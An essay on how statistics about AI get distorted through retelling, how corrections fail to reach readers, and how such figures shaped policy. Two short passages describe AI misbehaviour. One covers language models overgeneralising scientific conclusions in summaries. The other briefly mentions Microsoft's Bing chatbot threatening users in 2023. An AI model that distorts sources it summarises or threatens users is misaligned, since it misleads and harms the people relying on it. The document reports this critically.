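In ten experiments with 11,000 participants, Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim found that news stories lost facts and became more opinionated and more negative with each retelling (*From Facts to Fake News*, Knowledge at Wharton). They told Grigorian and Ngoh (2022), in *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, that the effect was strongest when people thought they knew more than their audience, and that people retelling the news often meant to be helpful. The effect reversed when the good news was the more surprising part of the story.

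A bias towards bad news could distort claims about AI by making it seem either more or less capable than it is. "Robots will take 47% of jobs" and "95% of AI projects fail" are both gloomy, though the first makes the technology look powerful and the second makes it look useless.

Retelling a claim usually shortens it, and shortening alone loses detail. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of retelling from that of shortening, using 16 abstracts from a medical journal. One person cut an abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. Other people shortened the original directly to each length. The summaries made in a chain gave the paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. But when an early summary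 in the chain was good, the later ones were better than direct summaries, because the early one had already removed the clutter.

The most useful experiment for understanding how AI statistics change used economic forecasts. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), participants listened to a forecast and were paid to pass it on faithfully in a voice message. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and the speaker sounded either well informed or unsure. Other people then heard either the original or the retelling.

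Suppose listeners' views differ by *D* between two versions of the original forecast, and by *d* between the retellings of those versions. The share of information lost is then

$$1 - \frac{d}{D}$$

For the forecast itself, *D* was 1.37 and *d* was 0.88, which the paper reports as a 34% loss. For the forecast's reliability, *D* was 1.18 and *d* was 0.12, which it reports as a 91% loss. Calculating from these rounded values gives 36% and 90% instead. Either way, most of the forecast survived, but nearly all the information about its reliability disappeared.

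The speakers could recall the reliability when asked and considered it as important as the forecast, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. An on-screen reminder to mention both was enough to eliminate the difference in how much of each was lost.

Retelling made poorly supported forecasts seem more credible and well-supported ones less credible, while the average stayed the same. A well-supported AI finding could lose credibility in the same way if the people who repeat it leave out how good the evidence was. The effect may be weaker in writing, because a journalist can recheck the source before publishing.

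### Does novelty help a claim to spread?

Many people explain viral errors by saying that surprising claims spread further. They usually cite *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which covers rumours of all kinds on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Its data include about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of one original tweet and its retweets. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after adjusting for factors such as the original poster's number of followers.

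The abstract calls the 126,000 cascades "stories". But if ten people independently tweet the same rumour, that makes ten cascades, so there were fewer separate stories than the abstract implies.

Vosoughi and colleagues measured novelty by comparing rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours resembled those tweets less than true rumours did, and replies to false rumours expressed more surprise. The researchers say they can't claim that novelty causes retweets.

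The sample is also limited to claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had examined. Fact-checkers rarely examine routine true news, so the true claims were probably odd enough for someone to doubt them. Students checked another 13,240 cascades that the organisations had not covered and got nearly identical results, but that sample was also selective, because a program designed to detect rumours had chosen it.

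A retweet copies its original word for word, so the study can't explain why a number changes. At most, it may explain why one version lasts longer than another. For example, "AI will destroy 47% of jobs" may be more fun to share than a sentence about occupations that scored above 0.7.

### When AI does the retelling

AI systems now write many of the summaries people read to learn about research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific and medical texts. It checked whether each summary broadened the original conclusion by dropping a number or group, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into advice.

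Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for summaries, the number rose to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 89 with Llama 3.3 and 46 with DeepSeek. When they told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, it rose further to 80, 93 and 87. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had broad conclusions.

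Peters and Chin-Yee also report that AI summaries of full articles were "nearly five times more likely" than experts' summaries to generalise broadly. That figure is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than the ratio of percentages. In the British press release study, the odds of an exaggerated causal claim were 20 times higher after an exaggerated release, but the percentages were 81% after an exaggerated release and 18% otherwise, a ratio of about 4.5.

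Some of the changes the study counts are also fairly harmless. One model changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat to say that it "does not". The researchers finished testing in March 2025, so their results describe models that are now well out of date. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but most of the newer models in this study made more than the older ones.

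*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used one language model to judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model found a stronger claim in the abstract than in the discussion section. An AI system that can open only the free abstract may therefore start from the most confident version of the claim, and so may a person. Readers of Frey and Osborne's abstract, for example, found the 47% there without its disclaimer.

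Abstracts in AI research may be getting more confident too. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after AI writing tools spread, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed about as common. For 200-word abstracts, the drop amounts to about one fewer hedge in every twelve abstracts. The timing is consistent with AI tools removing hedges, but it doesn't show that they did.

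### Who gains from which error?

Most errors about AI help somebody.

| Who | Error that helps them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials | Crediting technology for job losses with duller causes | Kunshan's publicity department on Foxconn's 60,000 workers |
| Vendors | Making change look too fast for customers to manage alone | Dell's 85% of jobs in 2030 |
| Consultancies | A large total that gets their name into the news | Oxford Economics' 20 million factory jobs |
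| AI companies | Making a model look more capable | OpenAI's "previously unsolved" Erdős problems |
| Critics of AI | Treating one result as true of AI in general | METR's 19% without its date |
| Campaigners | Blaming one cause for a complicated loss | Andrew Yang's campaign and the 88% |
| News outlets | A short, alarming headline | The 75,000 jobs AI "steals" in France |

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that researchers also have incentives to exaggerate. Private money dominates AI and investors expect quick results, so researchers gain by overstating how new their work is and playing down its problems. Thais gives examples but doesn't measure how often this happens. People who try to correct hype can also overshoot. The same paper called language models "perhaps of limited practical utility", a judgement that dated quickly.

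A claim can also serve unexpected interests. The claim that 95% of AI projects fail sounds bad for the industry, but it helps anyone offering a remedy, including the group that published the report. Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs may bring tighter regulation for Anthropic, but it also advertises how capable the company's product is.

Nearly every error benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary afterwards proves little about why the error was made. A better test would be whether people's mistakes favour their own side more often than chance would. Some mistakes clearly favour the other side. Masley overstated AI's projected water use while arguing that others had exaggerated it, and the mix-up in the abstract of Martínez's critical paper made GPT-4 look better.

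### Errors that need no motive

Several of the largest errors were clerical or arithmetical, such as the wrong unit in the Chilean water document, the IFR's low count of Chinese factory workers and the 250% rise in Dongguan's output. Anyone can make such mistakes, whatever they think of AI. But motives may affect how long an error lasts, because people probably check a number less carefully when it suits their argument.

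People can also drop qualifiers without a motive, as the voice messages show. That is enough to explain how "perhaps a decade or two" became "by the 2030s" and how METR's trial came to be repeated without its date.

It explains the Foxconn story less well, because an official added a cause to that story. Weil's post about the Erdős problems also added something, although he would have written the same sentence if he had misunderstood "listed as open".

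### The step at which each claim changed

The table gives the earliest step at which each claim is known to have gone wrong or changed meaning. "Announcement" covers press releases, policy summaries and companies' own reports and posts. The 65% claim is missing because its original is lost.

| Step | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 47% of US jobs at risk | A probability became "a rough timeline" |
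| Source | 95% of AI projects fail | A share of organisations became a failure rate |
| Source | 470 robots per 10,000 workers in China | The count left out most factory workers |
| Source | Data centre in Cerrillos | A document used the wrong unit |
| Announcement | 14% of jobs in 32 countries | "Highly automatable" became "may be lost" |
| Announcement | GPT-4 in the "top 10%" | The February comparison group disappeared |
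| Announcement | Ten Erdős problems | "Listed as open" became "previously unsolved" |
| First news stories | 85% of jobs in 2030 | "Estimated" disappeared |
| First news stories | 300 million jobs | Exposed parts of jobs became lost jobs |
| First news stories | 11.7% of US wages | Wages became workers |
| First news stories | Half of entry-level office jobs | "One to five years" became "within five years" |
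| First news stories | 19% gap for young workers | A gap between groups became a fall |
| First news stories | 75,000 contracts in France | Fewer hires became destroyed jobs |
| First news stories | Foxconn's 60,000 workers | An official's explanation became a fact |
| First news stories | Six jobs per robot | A local estimate became a general one |
| First news stories | AI reads better than people | Marking words in a paragraph became reading |
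| Later repetition | 90% of a Dongguan factory's staff | One process became a factory, then a company |
| Later repetition | 20 million factory jobs | "Up to" disappeared |
| Later repetition | 88% of factory job losses | Productivity became automation |
| Later repetition | A bottle of water per email | An email became any prompt |
| Later repetition | Ten times a Google search | Cost became electricity |
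| Later repetition | Programmers 19% slower | The date and the tools disappeared |

Seven of the 22 claims had changed before any journalist repeated them. Comparing this with the British study doesn't show that AI researchers and companies exaggerate less than health researchers do. Even if the 22 were a random sample of AI claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 53% because of chance alone.

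The claims in the table are far from a random sample. Most became well known partly because something went wrong, and statistics that people repeated accurately for years are missing. Claims that circulated for longer also had more chances to change late. Some rows are debatable, and a claim that changed at several steps appears only once. The table shows that a claim can change at any of the four steps, but not how often each step is responsible, or whether errors that overstate AI are more common than errors that understate it. To find that out, researchers would have to take a random sample of AI studies and follow each one's headline figure, whether or not it became famous.

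## Do corrections reach the people who believed the claim?

Critics or authors have publicly corrected most of the figures traced so far, but people still use many of the old versions. An incorrect claim can persist because nobody corrects it, because the people who believed it never see the correction, or because they see the correction and go on believing or citing the claim anyway. MIT plainly disowned a famous study of AI in May 2025, but it did so late, and the news reached only some of the places that had repeated the result.

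### The study of 1,018 scientists

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported what looked like unusually strong evidence that AI speeds up research. He described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given 1,018 scientists a tool that suggested recipes for new materials with the properties they asked for. The company introduced the tool in three waves and chose the order at random, so the scientists still waiting for it would have made a fair comparison group.

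According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. Patent filings rose by 39% and product innovation by 17%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the robot study, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* Futurism reports that *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered it.

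*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025) describes how the doubts began. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the technology sounded too good for when the company was said to have introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the study described, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate. Both companies later told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

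There were other warning signs. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in a September draft, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. In January 2025 Corning complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered.

People who knew about materials could have spotted problems sooner. The paper used a single scale to measure the novelty of materials ranging from metal alloys to biomaterials. The BS Detector's author, who has a background in materials science, thinks such a scale makes no sense, but he had not read the paper when newspapers covered it because the result seemed unsurprising. Robert Palgrave, another critic of AI materials research, had questioned the paper's treatment of novelty when it first came out, but his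 doubts evidently did not stop economists from relying on it.

Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. He told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

### What MIT's statement changed

MIT reviewed the paper confidentially in February 2025 and publicly disowned it on 16 May, nearly 19 weeks after Elkan's email. MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It cited student privacy law and did not explain what the review had found. MIT had told the author to withdraw the paper from an online repository. When he didn't, the university asked the repository to mark it as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings.

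The delay gave the claim time to reach a briefing for the US Congress. On 27 March, when MIT already had serious doubts, the Congressional Research Service published *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), which presented the 44% as fact. The briefing summarised three studies. In two of them, AI helped less experienced workers most, while in Toner-Rodgers's it helped those who were already productive. The briefing attributed this difference to the different tools, but the difference probably never existed.

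The Congressional Research Service corrected the briefing well. In a version dated the same day as MIT's statement, it removed the study, rewrote the comparison and added a note naming the paper and quoting the warning. Anyone who opens the current version will see the correction, but the uncorrected March version remains in an outside archive and in any copies readers saved.

Some coverage of the result stayed online after MIT disavowed the study. The Decoder reported the disavowal in a separate article, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, which acknowledged that the site had covered the study. But its first article, *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, was still online in 2026. So was a post by the law firm Reed Smith, *Recent AI paper cites evidence that AI positively impacts scientific R&D*, which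 called the paper perhaps the first "real world" causal evidence of its kind. The European Central Bank had also referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

It is harder to tell whether researchers still cite it. The entry for Toner-Rodgers's paper in IDEAS, an index of economics papers, shows the full abstract without a warning. The only hint is the phrase "revised May 2025", which presumably refers to the withdrawal. IDEAS lists just two works that cite the paper, both from before MIT's statement. It must be missing many, since Acemoglu and Autor said the paper was already discussed "extensively" in the literature.

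The disavowal removes one reason to believe that AI greatly benefits materials scientists, but none of this is evidence that AI fails to help them. The question is as unsettled as it was before November 2024.

### A retraction that gave no reason

A peer-reviewed study of ChatGPT in education had a similar problem. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis in a Springer Nature journal. They pooled the results of 51 earlier studies and reported a "large positive impact" on learning performance, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*. In a passage quoted in Government Technology, they also suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

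Springer Nature retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, 50 weeks after publication. It cited only "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", and the authors did not respond to its messages about the retraction. Readers therefore can't tell whether the true effect is smaller, absent or unknown. Ben Williamson, an education researcher, objected that two and a half years after ChatGPT's release was too early for such an analysis (University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026)). Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reported the retraction but broadened the claim from ChatGPT to AI in general, and from learning better to learning "faster and better".

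By then other researchers had cited the paper 504 times, including 262 times in Springer Nature's own journals, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Integrity Breach*. The blogger found no sign that anyone had flagged the citing papers for review. Many of those papers may mention the study only in passing and need no change, but Springer Nature could have used its own journals to contact the researchers behind about half of them.

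A third retraction was more informative. The American Psychological Association published a survey in April 2026 on how generative AI affects people's confidence in their work, then retracted it by mid-September because the author would not share the data with the editors (Retraction Watch, *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, 2026). This doesn't prove the result wrong, but readers can see why they shouldn't rely on it.

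### Do people who see a correction believe it?

Corrections mostly reduce false belief among people who see them, at least for a while. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim and a fact-check, and some saw neither. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

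*The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports shorter-lived effects from experiments in the United States, Britain and Canada. Fact-checks immediately made people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement did not persist, even among people who had seen several fact-checks.

A claim can also keep affecting people's reasoning after they accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In Johnson and Seifert's classic experiment, published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards about details such as the thick smoke, many people still blamed the paint. They blamed it much less often if the correction also gave another cause, such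 as arson.

A falsehood usually has only a small lingering effect after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of this effect, with 6,527 participants, and found that people who had read a falsehood and its correction were only slightly worse informed than people who had never read the falsehood (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when people had heard the claim repeatedly or some time before the correction.

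None of these experiments tested statistics about AI. If the results carry over, the claim that 65% of children will do jobs that don't exist yet would be close to the hardest kind to correct. People have heard it for years, the original source is lost, and critics have no better percentage to offer.

### Most people never see it

In a laboratory, everyone in the treatment group sees the fact-check. Outside, suppose 10,000 people read a false figure and 500 of them later come across a fact-check as effective as those in Porter and Wood's experiments. The average belief of the whole group then moves by

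$$0.59 \times \frac{500}{10{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

points on the five-point scale. Reaching twice as many readers would do as much good as making the fact-check twice as persuasive, and is probably easier.

Social media sites can attach a correction to the false post itself. On X, users write "community notes", which the site displays once people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and compared those that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, users reposted the post 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 12%. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that about three quarters of the reposts a post would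 have received without a note had already happened by the time the note appeared.

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a claim is true, which could help corrections reach them. But in an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people who relied on AI to check facts for a month became worse at spotting misinformation once they no longer had the AI (Conner-Simons, 2026, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*).

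### Researchers keep citing findings that failed

Scholars often miss corrections too, although they have more reason than most readers to look for them. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to studies that three large projects had tried to replicate in psychology, economics and the general science journals *Nature* and *Science*. Findings that failed to replicate had received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The difference did not shrink after the failures were published, and only 12% of later citations to the nonreplicable findings mentioned the failure.

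"Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones" suggests that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results. If surprising findings are both more appealing to cite and less likely to be true, the failure to replicate did not itself attract the citations. The university's press release misleadingly described the paper's result by saying that papers that can't be replicated "are cited 153 times more", which sounds like a ratio but refers to 153 extra citations.

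Von Hippel (2022) compared citations of 98 psychology papers before and after someone tried to replicate them. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication.

Citation counts make the problem look worse than it is, because some authors cite a bad paper to criticise it. A tool called RetractoBot emails researchers who have cited retracted work. *Retractobot you cited a retracted paper* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes getting one of these emails and jokes that the tool had misunderstood why the paper was cited.

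Retractions can also affect sound work. In *Retraction Backlash*, Mole describes research by economists at Boston University and MIT, which found that when a journal retracts one study, related studies lose 5% to 10% of their citations. Some of that loss may reflect sensible caution about a field, but a sound study of AI in laboratories could lose citations because another study was invented.

### How the corrections in these cases fared

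The table shows how long after publication each disputed version received its first prominent correction. The entry for METR's 19% figure records an update rather than a correction, because the original result was sound for its time.

| Claim | Who corrected it | Time taken | What happened to the original | Old version still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of children in jobs that don't exist yet | BBC, Doxtdator | 16 months after the World Economic Forum's report | Lost | Yes, in August 2026 |
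| 47% of US jobs at risk | Frey and Osborne, Coelli and Borland | About 5 years | The 2016 version kept the "rough timeline" | Yes, called a prediction in 2023 |
| Foxconn's 60,000 workers | Foxconn | Weeks | Futurism left its first story online | Yes, in old articles |
| 88% of factory job losses | Houseman | 3 years | AP's fact check unchanged | Yes, in September 2026 |
| GPT-4 in the "top 10%" | Martínez | About 2 months | Final study of the exam left out the percentile | Yes, sometimes with the criticism |
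| 470 robots per 10,000 workers in China | IFR, after Michael's criticism | About 17 months | IFR issued a new figure | Yes, in old articles |
| 44% more materials | MIT | 6 months | Congressional briefing corrected, some articles left online | Yes, in old articles |
| Data centre in Cerrillos | Hao, after Masley's criticism | About 7 months | Author published a corrected sentence | In copies already printed |
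| Programmers 19% slower | METR | 7 months | METR published a separate update | Yes, in July 2026 |
| 95% of AI projects fail | Outside critics; MIT only distanced itself | Days | Off MIT's website within a month | Yes, in May 2026 |
| Ten Erdős problems | Bloom | Days | Most posts deleted | Mainly as an example of hype |
| ChatGPT's "large positive impact" on learning | Springer Nature | 50 weeks | Retracted | Yes, in papers that cite it |

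The clearest successes are the Erdős posts, the Cerrillos sentence and the congressional briefing. In each case, one person or organisation controlled the text and was willing to change it. No single person or organisation can do that for the 65% claim, because it has been repeated across dozens of books, speeches and websites.

Corrections also seem to work better when they replace the false claim with something else, as the warehouse experiment would suggest. Hao could print a new ratio and the IFR could publish 166, but critics of the 95% figure can offer only a shaky 25%. Bloom had a further advantage because he ran the website that OpenAI's researchers were citing.

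Corrections can fail even when they come quickly or from the source of the figure. METR openly announced newer results to update its own figure, but a Chinese news site still ran the old number five months later. Frey and Osborne also corrected claims about their own figure, but they weakened the correction by sometimes calling their study a prediction. Foxconn issued a denial within weeks, but that wasn't enough, and the denial was also in its own interest.

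This pattern comes from only twelve cases and has not been tested. The clearest successes all date from 2025, so the uncorrected versions have had less time to resurface. These successes also involved simple mistakes, such as a wrong unit, which are easier to admit than a misleading interpretation. The table includes only claims that someone corrected.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether corrections work better when they include a replacement figure. They could find 400 web pages that repeat a wrong AI statistic and email each owner a correction, adding a replacement figure for a randomly chosen half. If 15% of the owners who received only the correction changed their pages, compared with 30% of those who also received the figure, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

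## What part have these figures played in AI policy?

The Congressional Research Service removed the invented study on materials from its briefing, but by then members of Congress had had seven weeks to read the uncorrected version. It is unknown whether any of them acted on it. Politicians do use disputed figures about AI. Betsy DeVos cited the 65% claim to argue that schools had to change, and Andrew Yang's campaign defended his warnings about automation with the research behind the 88% figure. It is much harder to find a law or budget that would have been different without these figures.

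Frey and Osborne's study is the best one to check, because three prominent institutions had made their own calculations from it by early 2016.

### The White House and low-paid workers

The Council of Economic Advisers published the American calculation on 22 February 2016 in *Technology and Innovation*, a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The council's economists grouped occupations by their median hourly wage in 2010 and took the median of Frey and Osborne's scores in each group. The median score was 0.83 for occupations paying under $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more.

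The 0.83 figure is a median, the middle value when all the values are in order, so it is not the share of low-paid jobs at risk. An invented economy with five low-paid occupations shows the difference.

| Occupation | Score | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 100,000 |
| B | 0.90 | 100,000 |
| C | 0.83 | 100,000 |
| D | 0.40 | 600,000 |
| E | 0.20 | 100,000 |

The median score is 0.83, but only 30% of the workers are in occupations above Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7. The council's economists don't say whether they gave larger occupations more weight. If they did, at least half of low-paid jobs were in occupations scoring 0.83 or more, which isn't the same as 83% of jobs.

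The economists wrote that robots would not affect every part of the economy, and that most economists thought mass unemployment from technology was unlikely. But they left out that Frey and Osborne had said they weren't estimating how many jobs would be automated. They also described the scores as probabilities that an occupation "will be automated into obsolescence".

Reporters went further. The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) gave low-wage workers an 83% chance of having their jobs "taken over by robots in the years ahead". HuffPost's *White House Predicts Robots May Take Over Many Jobs That Pay $20* called the figure a forecast that these workers "will lose their jobs to robots". The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* instead looked up the source and, under the heading "Guesses In, Garbage Out", traced the percentages to Frey and Osborne's 70 hand-labelled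 occupations.

Ten months later the White House changed how it described the figure. Its December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, claimed that automation would put "pressure" on 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour. The accompanying chart has the same three numbers as the February chart, but they are labelled as shares of jobs in the title and still as median probabilities on the axis. The December report also usefully added the OECD paper's rival estimate of 9%, and it kept an "if" before the suggestion that workers would be displaced.

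In February the economists wrote that their data "demonstrate the need for a robust training and education agenda", then named two existing policies. President Obama had signed the first, a law on job training, in July 2014, and his administration had launched the second, a programme called TechHire, in March 2015. The council's 83% figure can't have prompted either of them, though officials may have known Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper. The argument for training also needed only the pattern that low-paid occupations scored higher than well-paid ones, so it would have been just as strong if the figure had been 60%.

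### Fifteen million British jobs

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, gave a British version of these figures to the Trades Union Congress on 12 November 2015. In his speech, *Labour's share* (Haldane, 2015), he said that up to 15 million UK jobs could be at risk of automation.

Bank staff had sorted occupations into three groups, each with roughly a third of jobs. Occupations in the high-risk group had a probability of automation above 66%. Haldane also said that 1.8 million people were unemployed, or 5.3% of the workforce, which implies that about 32 million were in work. Counting jobs in high-risk occupations, as Frey and Osborne did, would therefore have given about 11 million.

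The 15 million came from a different sum, in which the Bank multiplied each occupation's probability *p* by its number of workers *n* and added up the results:

$$\text{jobs at risk} = \sum_i p_i \, n_i$$

Haldane told his audience that hairdressers were safe, but they had a 33% probability of automation, so every three hairdressers added one job to the total. The sum is a legitimate average over what might turn out to be automatable. However, it isn't comparable with the 47%, and few people who heard both numbers could have known that.

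Haldane kept more qualifiers than the White House did. He called the 15 million a "broad brush estimate" of jobs "potentially automatable" and warned that such projections "may be far too pessimistic". The Bank of England's own summary of the speech, *Labour's Share* (2015), began with evidence that technology had raised wages over the centuries. *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015) changed "up to 15 million" to "some fifteen million". Its headline also attributed the warning to the Bank, although Haldane's text began with a note that the views were not necessarily the Bank's.

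Haldane then discussed shorter working hours, retraining and redistribution, and suggested that governments think about them "if only on insurance grounds". None of this committed anyone to act. In its central forecast that month, the Bank even assumed that labour's share of national income would recover to its historical average, which one would not expect if machines were about to take over millions of jobs.

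### Two-thirds of jobs in developing countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to poorer countries, weighting them by employment in each country. The report estimated that two-thirds of jobs there could be susceptible to automation in the coming decades "from a pure technological standpoint". This method assumes that an occupation in Ethiopia is as automatable as its American counterpart.

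Their chart also has a second, lower set of estimates, which allows for the slower spread of earlier technologies in poor countries. They added that low wages made machines less profitable, and that large-scale net job losses "should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term".

The World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, soon used the higher set. In *The World Bank Group's Mission to End Extreme Poverty*, Kim (2016) said research had "predicted" that 69% of jobs in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia were "threatened by automation", though he added "if this is true". By May 2017 the claim had reached Business Insider, whose article *The head of the World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* reported that two-thirds of jobs in the developing world "may be lost".

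Other institutions repeated the estimates with different mistakes. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) reproduced both sets and explained why the lower one mattered. But it claimed that two-thirds of jobs were susceptible "both in Africa and elsewhere", although the World Bank had given 50% to 60% for the United States and Europe. Global Solutions Initiative's *The Future of Jobs and Growth* (2022), a policy brief for the G20 countries, cited Frey and Osborne and the World Bank as if they were independent sources, although both relied on the same 70 labels.

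Kim used the percentages to argue for more spending on health, education and skills, and a World Bank blog post links the figures to his request for more capital. Governments had good reasons to fund schools and clinics before the 85% estimate for Ethiopian jobs was published, so it's hard to identify a project that would have failed without it.

A figure can still influence policy without determining it. It may get a subject onto an agenda or help a minister defend a plan already made. Both effects are hard to trace, and a lack of documentary evidence doesn't show that the figure had no influence.

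### A hundred million jobs, according to ChatGPT

A newer figure has a much weaker basis than the 47%. On 6 October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report from the minority side of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. They estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They got this number by asking ChatGPT to go through the government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do.

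Using a language model to rate tasks can be defensible. The Stanford payroll study used such ratings only to sort occupations into groups before measuring employment, while the Senate staff treated their model's answers as the result.

The report's table lists 3,310,372 fast-food and counter workers, or 89%, as replaced. Changing the 89% by half a percentage point would move that count by about 18,600, so the last four digits are meaningless. The table also lists 40% of registered nurses as replaced. If that means AI could do 40% of nurses' tasks, the count assumes hospitals would then employ 40% fewer nurses. The report's summary doesn't explain how predictions about tasks became numbers of jobs or name the version of ChatGPT used.

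The staff were open about some of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". They also quoted both ranges in Dario Amodei's forecast, which many journalists had not done. But the report's title includes the 100 million figure without mentioning ChatGPT.

Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the Senate Democrats' report a "ChatGPT-based analysis", though not in the headline. Three days later the committee held a hearing on AI. The trade site MeriTalk, in its coverage of the hearing, attributed the 100 million figure to a "congressional report" and wrote that most of those affected worked in jobs such as fast food, accounting and truck driving. Those three occupations account for 5.3 million of the 100 million in the report's table.

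The staff used the figure to support a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, seats for workers on company boards and a ban on share buybacks. At the hearing the sociologist Juliet Schor (2025) also argued for the 32-hour week. The number of people machines displace matters to the case for a robot tax but not to the staff's argument against buybacks, which was that they do nothing for the productive economy.

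### How much evidence should a policy need?

If officials often use weak numbers, one remedy is to require better evidence before they act. Researchers disagree about how strict that requirement should be.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence and be designed to produce more of it. In an earlier version, put online in 2024, 17 of them wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

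Several figures in earlier sections strengthen their case. A government that subsidised robots in 2024 to catch up with China's reported 470 robots per 10,000 workers would have been responding to a gap that didn't exist. TechHire partly aimed to prepare 17- to 29-year-olds for software development and other IT jobs, which Frey and Osborne's model had rated as fairly safe from automation. Language models can now do much of that work. People who trained in 2015 probably had some good years before that, but a large and irreversible programme based on the 2013 scores would have trained people for the wrong occupations.

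Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that too high a standard of proof favours doing nothing, though they do not object to evidence itself. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, and that companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

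They also warn against taking comfort from a clean record, and note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The arithmetic supports them. If every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine safe launches in a row would still happen fairly often:

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

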